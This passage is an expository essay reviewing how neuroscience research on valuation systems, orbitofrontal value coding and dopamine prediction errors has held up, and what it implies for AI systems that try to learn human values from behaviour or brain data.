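Muehlhauser's second proposal partly answers Alexander. It began with a puzzle about reference dependence. Muehlhauser asked how people can be said to want a particular state of the world if their senses register only changes from a baseline. A commenter pointed out that people care whether they have $2 or $2,000,000 in the bank, even though no nerve connects them to the bank's computers. So the brain must be able to value things it knows about only indirectly.

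In 2012 Muehlhauser found a candidate for this ability in a book chapter by Peter Dayan, who had helped to link dopamine to prediction errors. Dayan described three systems that assign values to actions:

- Model-based valuation plans ahead. The animal learns which actions lead to which outcomes, searches through the possibilities, and rates each action by what its outcome is worth to the animal now.
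- Model-free valuation uses the stored results of past actions. The animal remembers how good an action has turned out to be, but not which outcome made it good.
- Pavlovian valuation consists of inborn tendencies to approach some things and withdraw from others.

Suppose an animal has learned to press a lever for cheese, and then someone poisons the cheese. If the animal knows about the poison, model-based valuation immediately gives the lever a low value. Model-free valuation doesn't, because the stored value of pressing the lever contains no information about cheese. Say this value is 1, each poisoned meal counts as −1, and the step size is 0.1. After the first poisoned meal, the temporal difference rule lowers the value to 1 + 0.1 × (−1 − 1) = 0.8, which is still positive. The value doesn't fall below zero until the seventh poisoned meal.

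Pavlovian valuation can fail even more persistently. In one experiment, food moved away when animals approached it and came closer when they retreated, yet the animals kept approaching. The Pavlovian system differs from the model-free one because its responses are inborn. Pavlov's dogs had to learn that a bell meant food, but not how to respond to the expected food. In the model-free system, an animal repeats an action, such as pressing a lever, because that action was rewarded before.

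Muehlhauser hoped that these three systems could explain why people's choices don't fit a single utility function. In one experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When told that one programme would save 200 people for certain, 72% chose it over a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When told that 400 people would die under the same programme, only 22% chose it. A utility function over outcomes can't produce both results, because the outcomes are the same.

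In 2004, Thomas Nielsen and Finn Jensen developed algorithms that learn a utility function from inconsistent choices by treating the inconsistencies as random errors. Muehlhauser and Helm suggested treating them instead as cases in which the other systems "overruled" the model-based one. If neuroscientists could predict when this happens, researchers might recover a "hidden" utility function from the model-based system.

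Suppose a woman chooses her lunch on 100 days. On 50 of them she orders the evening before, and picks salad 45 times. On the other 50 she chooses at the counter, where she can see the cake, and picks salad only 15 times. If her inconsistencies are random errors, she mildly prefers salad, which she chose on 60 of the 100 days. But if the sight of cake triggers a Pavlovian response that overrides her planning, only the evening orders show what she values, and she strongly prefers salad.

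This would be useful if it worked, but Muehlhauser called the results "a little promising" and said it was too early to tell whether they would help with CEV. He noted that nobody knew how the three systems interact before a choice, how they combine to produce it, or whether the model-based system uses anything like a coherent utility function. Later experiments tested whether the three systems are even separate.

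Eliezer Yudkowsky was more suspicious. Muehlhauser had described the theory to him at a party and then opened his post with a version of Yudkowsky's reply that compared the news to finding an enormous gift basket at his front door. Yudkowsky objected that he had said something significantly different. He distrusted the idea of keeping only the one of the three systems with a coherent utility function, because it sounded like the correct answer and would make CEV much easier. He expected to hear afterwards that love and friendship "were actually in the other two".

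Whether he was right to worry depends on how the systems differ. Dayan allows that all three might share one utility function for outcomes and still recommend different actions, because two of them take shortcuts. The poisoned cheese is a case like this. The animal's stored value for the lever is out of date, and since the animal doesn't value poison, ignoring that stored value loses nothing. But if a parent's urge to pick up a crying baby is Pavlovian, and planning alone would give the baby's comfort less weight, ignoring the urge removes something the parent cares about.

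Other readers extended the worry. One suspected that much of our fun comes from instinctive actions, so a world built to fit our plans might not be much fun. Muehlhauser answered that, on reflection, we would want to redesign our minds so that getting what we want gives us pleasure. Another reader pointed out that natural selection had acted only on the combined output of the three systems, so there was no reason to trust any one of them in isolation.

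### From what moves people to what should

Even a complete account of the three systems would describe only what moves people. In a 2011 LessWrong discussion, a commenter asked Muehlhauser why he called the firing pattern behind a choice "value", and suggested that it might be something to edit out, like pain, or to reverse. The commenter used "motivation" to mean the considerations that *should* move a person, and thought people's usual behaviour was a poor guide to these because they might do better by acting differently.

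"Uh oh," Muehlhauser replied. "How did 'should' sneak its way into our discussion?" He was using words like "value" and "desire" as neuroscientists do, to describe whatever drives behaviour that looks goal-seeking. He wanted to get the description right first, and later use it to answer questions about what people or a Friendly AI should do. The commenter accepted this as a clarification but remained deeply sceptical that the description would help.

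Muehlhauser's reply is a fair defence of the tutorial, but it doesn't cover his Arrow post, which uses firing rates directly as input to an AI's goals. The proposal for a hidden utility function is more careful, because it assumes that the model-based system is the one we would "reflectively endorse". That endorsement connects the description to a claim about value, but we can't get it from the recordings.

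Muehlhauser and Helm give examples that show why this matters. Mary wants cake but wishes she didn't. Anthony, a sociopath, reads about altruism and wishes he wanted to help others as most people do. Favouring the model-based system might give the result Mary would endorse. Anthony's case is harder because he may plan perfectly well for goals that leave other people out. Extracting the values his planning currently uses would miss his wish to have different ones. Muehlhauser and Helm propose extrapolating what people would value if they knew more and had more of the desires they want to have, but they list how to do this, and whose values to use, as open questions.

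### Why behaviour doesn't settle preferences

In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that this kind of gap also affects AIs that learn from behaviour. They divided a person into a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π = p(R), and has to work backwards to R. Many different pairs of p and R produce the same behaviour. The woman choosing lunch, for example, might fit any of these descriptions:

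- She wants salad, but the sight of cake sometimes leads her astray.
- She is perfectly rational and wants exactly what she picks, which is usually salad the evening before and cake at the counter.
- She wants the opposite of whatever she picks and is as bad as possible at getting it.
- She wants nothing and follows a fixed set of responses.

All four predict the same lunches, so observing more lunches won't distinguish between them. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that choosing the simplest explanation, the usual remedy in science, doesn't work either. Any explanation that reproduces the woman's behaviour has to contain enough information to describe it. The last three add only a line or two to that description, so they can't be much more complicated than the simplest explanation. The first also has to separate her wants from her mistakes, which may make it longer. An AI that chose one of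 the others could serve her very badly. To rule them out, it needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, such as that people usually try to get what they want, and it can't derive these from observations alone.

Brain recordings might narrow the choice. The proof concerns behaviour, and a brain that plans is physically different from one that follows a fixed set of responses. Recordings might even show that the sight of cake activates an inborn response while the woman's planning still favours salad. But they wouldn't show which of the two was the mistake. Perhaps she orders salad in the evening because she thinks she ought to, and enjoys her lunch only when she has cake. The claim that the model-based system holds her real values is a normative assumption.

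One reply on LessWrong was that people aren't imperfectly rational agents pursuing a utility function, so there is no best way to make them fit that model. An AI could instead learn to predict people without separating their wants from their mistakes, and then learn the concept of human motivation from examples that people had labelled. This avoids the separation that causes the problem in the proof, but whoever labels the examples supplies the normative assumptions.

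### Later accounts of what to look for

Kaj Sotala was one of the first readers to doubt the Arrow post. He suspected that its claims about the brain were dangerous oversimplifications and urged Muehlhauser to submit them to a peer-reviewed journal. Five years later, in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016), he proposed his own definition of human values. He thought it was a mistake to start from preferences, which economists treat as black boxes. In one test, children get the treats from whichever tray they *don't* point at. Three-year-olds understand the rule but often still point at the tray with five treats, so they get the two on the other tray. An AI that learned from their choices might conclude that they prefer fewer treats.

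Black-box preferences also give no guidance when the world changes. Under American law, landowners owned everything above their land until aeroplanes made this impractical. Congress then made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the change in 1946. To predict that people would accept this, an AI would have to know why they cared about owning land.

Sotala instead defines values as mental concepts that encode the brain's value function, in the reinforcement-learning sense of expected future reward. When certain situations have led to rewards, a person forms a concept that covers them and comes to value it for its own sake. He suggests that the brain marks this value with positive or negative feeling. The feeling spreads as value does in temporal difference learning. For example, someone afraid of snakes may come to dread zoos, and then any conversation that might lead to an invitation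 to one. The tutorial covers only the values of options measured just before a choice. Sotala's definition would help with this gap, because concepts keep their value when nobody is choosing between them.

But Sotala also has to decide which signals count. Neuroscientists distinguish "wanting" something from "liking" it, and different interventions can suppress one without the other. He gives priority to liking, because wanting without liking seems closer to a compulsion, and he calls this a preliminary conjecture. This priority works well for the reluctant smoker but less well for a man who saves money for his grandchildren to inherit, since he will never experience the result. The man may like the thought of it, but he values his grandchildren's future, and his own pleasure is a poor substitute for that.

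Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, thinks the main thing to understand is the system that produces values. In his account, large parts of the brain, including the cortex, start out knowing almost nothing and learn during a person's life. Inborn drives in the hypothalamus and brainstem supply the rewards for this learning, so an adult's values depend on both the drives and the person's experience. For someone building a brain-like AI, a readout of one adult's values would be less useful than knowing how the drives make people care about each other. Byrnes's account gives Yudkowsky's worry some support, because love and friendship would depend on inborn circuits even if people later take them into account when planning.

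In late 2025, Byrnes described one such drive, "approval reward", which makes it pleasant to think that people we admire approve of us. He traces much of our pride and many of our wishes about our own desires to it. If he is right, Mary's desire for cake and her wish not to want it both come from the brain's reward system. Alexander's "approving" would still differ from "wanting", but it wouldn't be an independent standard for judging what the reward system produces.

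Developers of current language models teach them preferences without any brain data. In the most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same question and say which is better. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r, so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

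If A scores one point higher than B, for example, the formula predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. The developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. Many developers also write down principles and have an AI judge answers against them, which at least makes some of the normative assumptions explicit.

The formula is a random utility model of the kind McFadden used. Only differences between scores matter, so the zero is as arbitrary as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. It also treats inconsistent choices as random errors, as Nielsen and Jensen did, so it can't identify choices in which habit or instinct overruled a person's judgement. Developers usually pool comparisons from many people. If Ann prefers answer x and Bob prefers answer y, their comparisons count equally, however strongly either feels, and the reward model gives x and y the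 same score.

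## How the neuroscience has held up since 2011

The tutorial relied mostly on neurons that help move the eyes. The argument over whether the brain holds a single cardinal value now centres on the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in *Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex encode economic value*, recorded neurons there while monkeys chose between juices. Such choices reveal an exchange rate, because if a monkey takes one drop of apple juice as often as three drops of grape, a drop of apple is worth three times as much to it. The activity of some neurons varied with the value of one juice on offer, and that of others varied with the value of whichever juice the monkey chose.

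The side on which a juice appeared did not affect how these neurons fired. That partly answers Muehlhauser's worry about Glimcher's reliance on eye movements, because the neurons encoded the value of the juice rather than of the movement. *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011) reviews a later experiment in which neurons for one juice also fired the same way whatever the alternative was. The tutorial's account requires a source of such values upstream of the choice circuit.

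### Neurons that rescale

These neurons adjust to the range of amounts on offer, though, so the same firing rate can stand for two drops in one session and ten in another. Suppose a monkey values one drop of apple juice as much as 2.5 drops of grape, and the experimenter offers up to 2 drops of apple and up to 10 of grape. If the neurons adjust fully, one drop of apple drives the apple neurons to 50% of their maximum, while four drops of grape drive the grape neurons to only 40%, even though the monkey prefers the four drops of grape.

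Rustichini, Conen and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions*, tested whether monkeys' choices depend on the range of juice amounts offered. In 220 sessions, they halved or doubled the range of one juice partway through. If monkeys simply compared firing rates, the exchange rate between the juices should have changed by a factor of two. The average ratio between the exchange rates before and after the change was 1.006, so some later stage of the decision must correct for the range. Conen and Padoa-Schioppa (2019), in *Partial adaptation to the value range in the macaque orbitofrontal cortex*, then found that the neurons adjust only partially to the range. To read values from these neurons, one would therefore need to know the recent range of offers, how far the neurons had adjusted, and how the later stage corrects for the range.

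In 2020, Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory tested whether this activity affects choices. *New insight into how brain neurons influence choices* (Bhandari, 2020) describes two experiments in which Sébastien Ballesta, Weikang Shi and colleagues stimulated the orbitofrontal cortex through electrodes. In one, a weak current made the neurons for both drinks fire faster, which predictably shifted choices towards one of them. The rescaling explains which one. In the example above, extra firing worth a quarter of the range adds 2.5 drops of grape but only half a drop of apple, which is worth 1.25 drops of grape, so the monkey should choose grape more often. In the other experiment, the monkeys saw the drinks one after the other. A stronger current during one offer disrupted how the monkeys valued that drink and made them more likely to choose the other.

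This is much better evidence than a correlation. Padoa-Schioppa thinks the same circuit probably helps people choose careers and spouses, but the monkeys chose only between drinks.

### The case against a common currency

Hayden and Niv's *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021) argues that the brain doesn't put options on a common cardinal scale by default, although it may be able to when necessary. A thirsty person offered an orange or a car can take the orange without working out what either is worth. Someone looking for a flat can compare the rents, and then compare the sizes only if the rents are similar. Rules of this kind reproduce many known patterns of choice, including the Allais paradox, without calculating values.

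A brain that used such rules would still contain neurons whose firing correlates with value, because attention, vigour and the identity of the reward all correlate with value. Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If neurons encode a cardinal value, two new stimuli that each signal 0.1 ml of juice should together produce the same response as one that signals 0.2 ml. They knew of no experiment that had tried this. The test would need care, because if a monkey values each extra drop less, its neurons should respond less than twice as strongly to 0.2 ml as to 0.1 ml.

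The two sides also interpret the rescaling differently. Hayden and Niv think it suggests a code for relative preference, while Padoa-Schioppa and Cai think the code is cardinal, with an adjustable gain. Rustichini and colleagues' recordings favour the cardinal interpretation within a session, because firing rose roughly linearly with the amount of juice, which a mere ranking would not require. Across sessions, firing rates alone don't provide a common scale.

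Hayden and Niv propose instead that animals learn what to do without learning how good each action is. Suppose four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A learner that adjusts its tendencies directly may end up with strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It always takes the third action, which is tied for best, but its strengths don't show that the fourth action is equally good or that the second is better than the first.

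One of the experiments they cite bears directly on Glimcher's argument that the brain must store something close to absolute value. Stefano Palminteri and colleagues had people learn which of two options brought rewards more often, and separately which of two others brought punishments less often. Later, these people tended to prefer the better option of the punishing pair to the worse option of the rewarding pair. Glimcher thought people mostly avoid this kind of mistake.

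Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, replies that a learner of this kind still needs a common currency, because it has to add up rewards as different as food and safety to decide whether to strengthen an action. But Sripada allows that the brain may use this currency only while learning, not while choosing. That would preserve the theory but undermine value extraction, because a recording made during a choice might show only the learned tendencies. Sripada also distinguishes the value that the brain uses from the utility defined by economists' axioms, so that context can affect the brain's value.

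Evidence from damage to the orbitofrontal cortex is also mixed. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai report that patients with such damage were more likely to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A when choosing between foods, which no consistent set of values can produce. But monkeys with damage there can still learn which objects bring rewards. Barack (2025), in *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, describes a rival theory in which the region represents the structure of the task, such as which rule currently applies, and value is only one part of that structure. Rodent studies also conflict. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018) report in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* that switching off part of the region in rats did not change their choices, as they had earlier found for another part. But Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices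 in mice*, and Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, found that choices did depend on the region.

Muehlhauser's claim that some neurons track how much an animal wants an option has held up well, at least for juice. He went further in his list of conclusions and gave utility a unit, spikes per second. That unit doesn't work for orbitofrontal neurons without a correction for the range of values on offer, and researchers still dispute whether the brain routinely uses a single cardinal value.

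### Dopamine and the prediction error

In the tutorial, dopamine neurons broadcast a single reward prediction error. *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (Dabney, Kurth-Nelson et al., 2020) tested a newer version of the theory, borrowed from AI, in which different neurons use different predictions. This version needs only one change to the temporal difference rule: each predictor has separate step sizes for positive errors (α⁺) and negative errors (α⁻).

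Suppose a reward is equally likely to be 0 or 10. A predictor stops changing on average when its upward and downward adjustments balance, which happens at the value V where

α⁺ × (10 − V) = α⁻ × V.

If the two step sizes are equal, V is 5, the average reward. If they differ, the predictor becomes optimistic or pessimistic, and the same reward can then be good news for one neuron and bad news for another:

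| Predictor | α⁺ : α⁻ | Prediction | Error if the reward is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 1 : 3 | 2.5 | +2.5 |
| Neutral | 1 : 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Optimistic | 3 : 1 | 7.5 | −2.5 |

Dabney and colleagues found this pattern in mice that randomly received one of seven amounts of liquid, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. When the amount was 5 microlitres, 13 of 40 dopamine neurons fired significantly above their baseline and 10 significantly below it. In another task, cues signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of a reward. Of 31 neurons, 10 responded optimistically to the 50% cue and 9 pessimistically, where chance would produce about 3 in total. Together, such neurons can represent the whole range of possible rewards as well as the average. On this account, dopamine neurons still signal prediction errors, but they don't all signal the same one.

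Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, challenged the idea that dopamine signals reward prediction error. They think dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning. In their model, when a reward arrives, the animal looks back for cues that preceded it more often than chance would explain. The model reproduces many of the classic results, so they designed eleven tests where the two theories predict different results, and measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens of mice.

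In one test, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random times, about 12 seconds apart on average. A prediction error should be largest for the first few drops and then shrink slightly as the mouse comes to expect sugar in that place. Instead, the dopamine response grew in every mouse, even though the mice had licked eagerly from the first drop. In another test, the researchers lengthened the delay between a sound and the sugar from 3 to 9 seconds. If delayed rewards are discounted, the sound should have lost value. The mice learned to wait longer, but their dopamine response to the sound did not change significantly.

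Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) defended the prediction error in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. They gave mice extra rewards in addition to those that followed a cue. When the extra rewards came without warning, the mice licked less in response to the original cue and released less dopamine. When a separate cue announced them, neither response changed. A model that learns by working backward from rewards does not easily explain this difference, because the original cue precedes none of the extra rewards in either case. Temporal difference learning can explain it if the time between trials is also given a value. Unannounced rewards raise that value, so the original cue signals a smaller improvement.

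*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) defends the looking-back theory, arguing that Qian and colleagues' conclusion is premature because mice may come to treat two cues as equivalent if both precede the same reward. Every cued reward would then still follow a cue of the familiar kind.

The newest evidence concerns the speed of learning. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026), Burke, Taylor and colleagues, including several of Jeong's co-authors, paired a tone with sugar water at intervals of either 60 or 600 seconds. Mice needed an average of 94 pairings to learn what the tone meant in the 60-second group and 8.8 in the 600-second group. Both groups therefore took about an hour and a half of training, and the 60-second group's extra pairings didn't help them learn sooner. The dopamine response to the tone appeared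 after 36 pairings in the 60-second group and 3.6 in the 600-second group.

In the rule Muehlhauser printed, the modeller chooses the step size α, and the rule does not make it ten times larger when rewards are ten times rarer. A modeller could add that scaling as an assumption, but Burke and colleagues' model predicts it. Still, the prediction error remains the standard theory. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, call it one of the most influential ideas in neuroscience, "although not without controversy". Even in Jeong and colleagues' model, the response to sugar eventually reflects how much the mouse wants it, so both theories leave some role for value.

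### Silencing the eye-movement neurons

Much of the tutorial's evidence about the choice itself came from LIP, the parietal area where firing rises to a threshold as a monkey judges moving dots. In 2016, Leor Katz and colleagues silenced LIP with a drug, and monkeys still judged the motion about as well as before. Silencing MT, an area that detects visual motion, made their judgments much worse, although activity in MT had predicted the monkeys' decisions less strongly than activity in LIP. The drug was clearly working in LIP, because it biased the monkeys' choices in a simpler task where they could look at either of two targets.

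Later experiments showed that LIP does play some role in these decisions. Yang Zhou and David Freedman found in 2019 that silencing it impaired judgements when the moving dots appeared in the part of the visual field that the silenced neurons covered. In 2022, Danique Jeurissen, Shadlen and colleagues found that silencing LIP biased monkeys' decisions at first. The monkeys compensated both within a session and over several sessions, apparently because other brain areas can take over.

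So LIP takes part in these decisions, but it doesn't fit well as the final common path the tutorial describes, which every choice must pass through. This also weakens Louie and Glimcher's delayed-juice experiment as evidence about what causes choices, because neural activity in one area can closely track a decision made in another.

### More options, more errors?

In the jam study that Muehlhauser cited, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a tasting table with either 24 jams or 6 in a Californian grocery shop. 60% of passing shoppers stopped at the larger display, compared with 40% at the smaller one. But only 3% of those who stopped at the larger display bought a jar, compared with 30% at the smaller one. This means about 2% of everyone who walked past the larger display bought jam, compared with 12% for the smaller one.

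This difference is striking, but it doesn't quite match the tutorial's prediction that noisy, normalized neurons should make people choose a worse jam more often. Most of the shoppers chose no jam, and nobody measured whether the buyers took home the one they liked best.

The effect also varies a great deal. A meta-analysis that Muehlhauser cites, by Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd (2010), combined 63 comparisons from 50 experiments and found an average effect of almost zero. Some experiments found that more options made people less willing to choose or less satisfied, and others found the reverse. In 2015, Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman analysed 99 observations and found that large assortments cause trouble under certain conditions, such as when the options are hard to compare or people don't know what they like. Neither result supports a general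 rule that choices become more random as options are added.

Experiments on normalization test the prediction more directly. In 2013, Louie, Mel Khaw and Glimcher asked people to choose between three snacks. The more valuable the worst snack was, the less reliably people chose the better of the other two, as expected if the worst snack's value lowered the firing rates for both. Sebastian Gluth and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020, after publicly registering their methods, and didn't find the effect. They didn't find it in a second experiment that tracked people's eyes, either. But the worst snack did attract people's gaze more when it was more valuable, so they proposed that value affects choices through attention.

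Ryan Webb, Glimcher and Louie replied that normalization does influence such choices, and the disagreement is partly about how to analyse the data. A large effect would probably have shown up in either analysis. Divisive normalization still describes many neurons well, particularly in the visual system, but its effect on human choices is disputed.

### Planning and habit in the two-step task

Muehlhauser's idea of a hidden utility function requires researchers to separate a person's model-based choices from those controlled by another system. The best-known attempt to do this in people uses the two-step task, which Nathaniel Daw, Samuel Gershman, Dayan and colleagues introduced in 2011.

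A player chooses between two symbols, left and right. The left symbol leads to a blue screen 70% of the time and a green screen 30% of the time, and the right symbol does the opposite. On the second screen the player chooses again and may win money, with odds that drift slowly. Suppose someone picks the left symbol, lands on the less likely green screen, and wins. A model-free learner will pick left again, because picking left ended in a reward. A model-based learner will switch to the right symbol, because it is more likely to lead to the green screen.

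Daw and colleagues found that people used a mixture of model-free and model-based learning. A win made them more likely to repeat their first choice, but the effect was smaller if the win followed an unlikely transition. Brain scans showed that prediction errors in the striatum reflected planning as well as stored rewards. This already complicated Muehlhauser's proposal, because a signal that researchers had associated with model-free learning also contained model-based information.

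In 2020, Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare cast doubt on the idea that people mix model-based and model-free learning in this task. They gave people much fuller instructions, with a story that explained each part of the task. For example, players flew on magic carpets that the wind sometimes blew to the wrong mountain. With these instructions, people's choices were almost entirely model-based. Feher da Silva and Hare also simulated players who were purely model-based but misunderstood the task, and the standard analysis wrongly classified them as partly model-free. They found evidence that many real players had misunderstood it too.

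The distinction still holds in animal experiments like the ones that inspired the poisoned-cheese example. In people, the two-step task is no longer a reliable way to tell the systems apart. This matters for finding the hidden utility function because the two explanations for a player's choices call for different corrections. If the player acted out of habit instead of following their plan, an AI should look for what the player was planning. If the player planned well but misunderstood the game, the plan itself is mistaken, and the AI has to correct the player's beliefs, as it would for Fred and his boxes.
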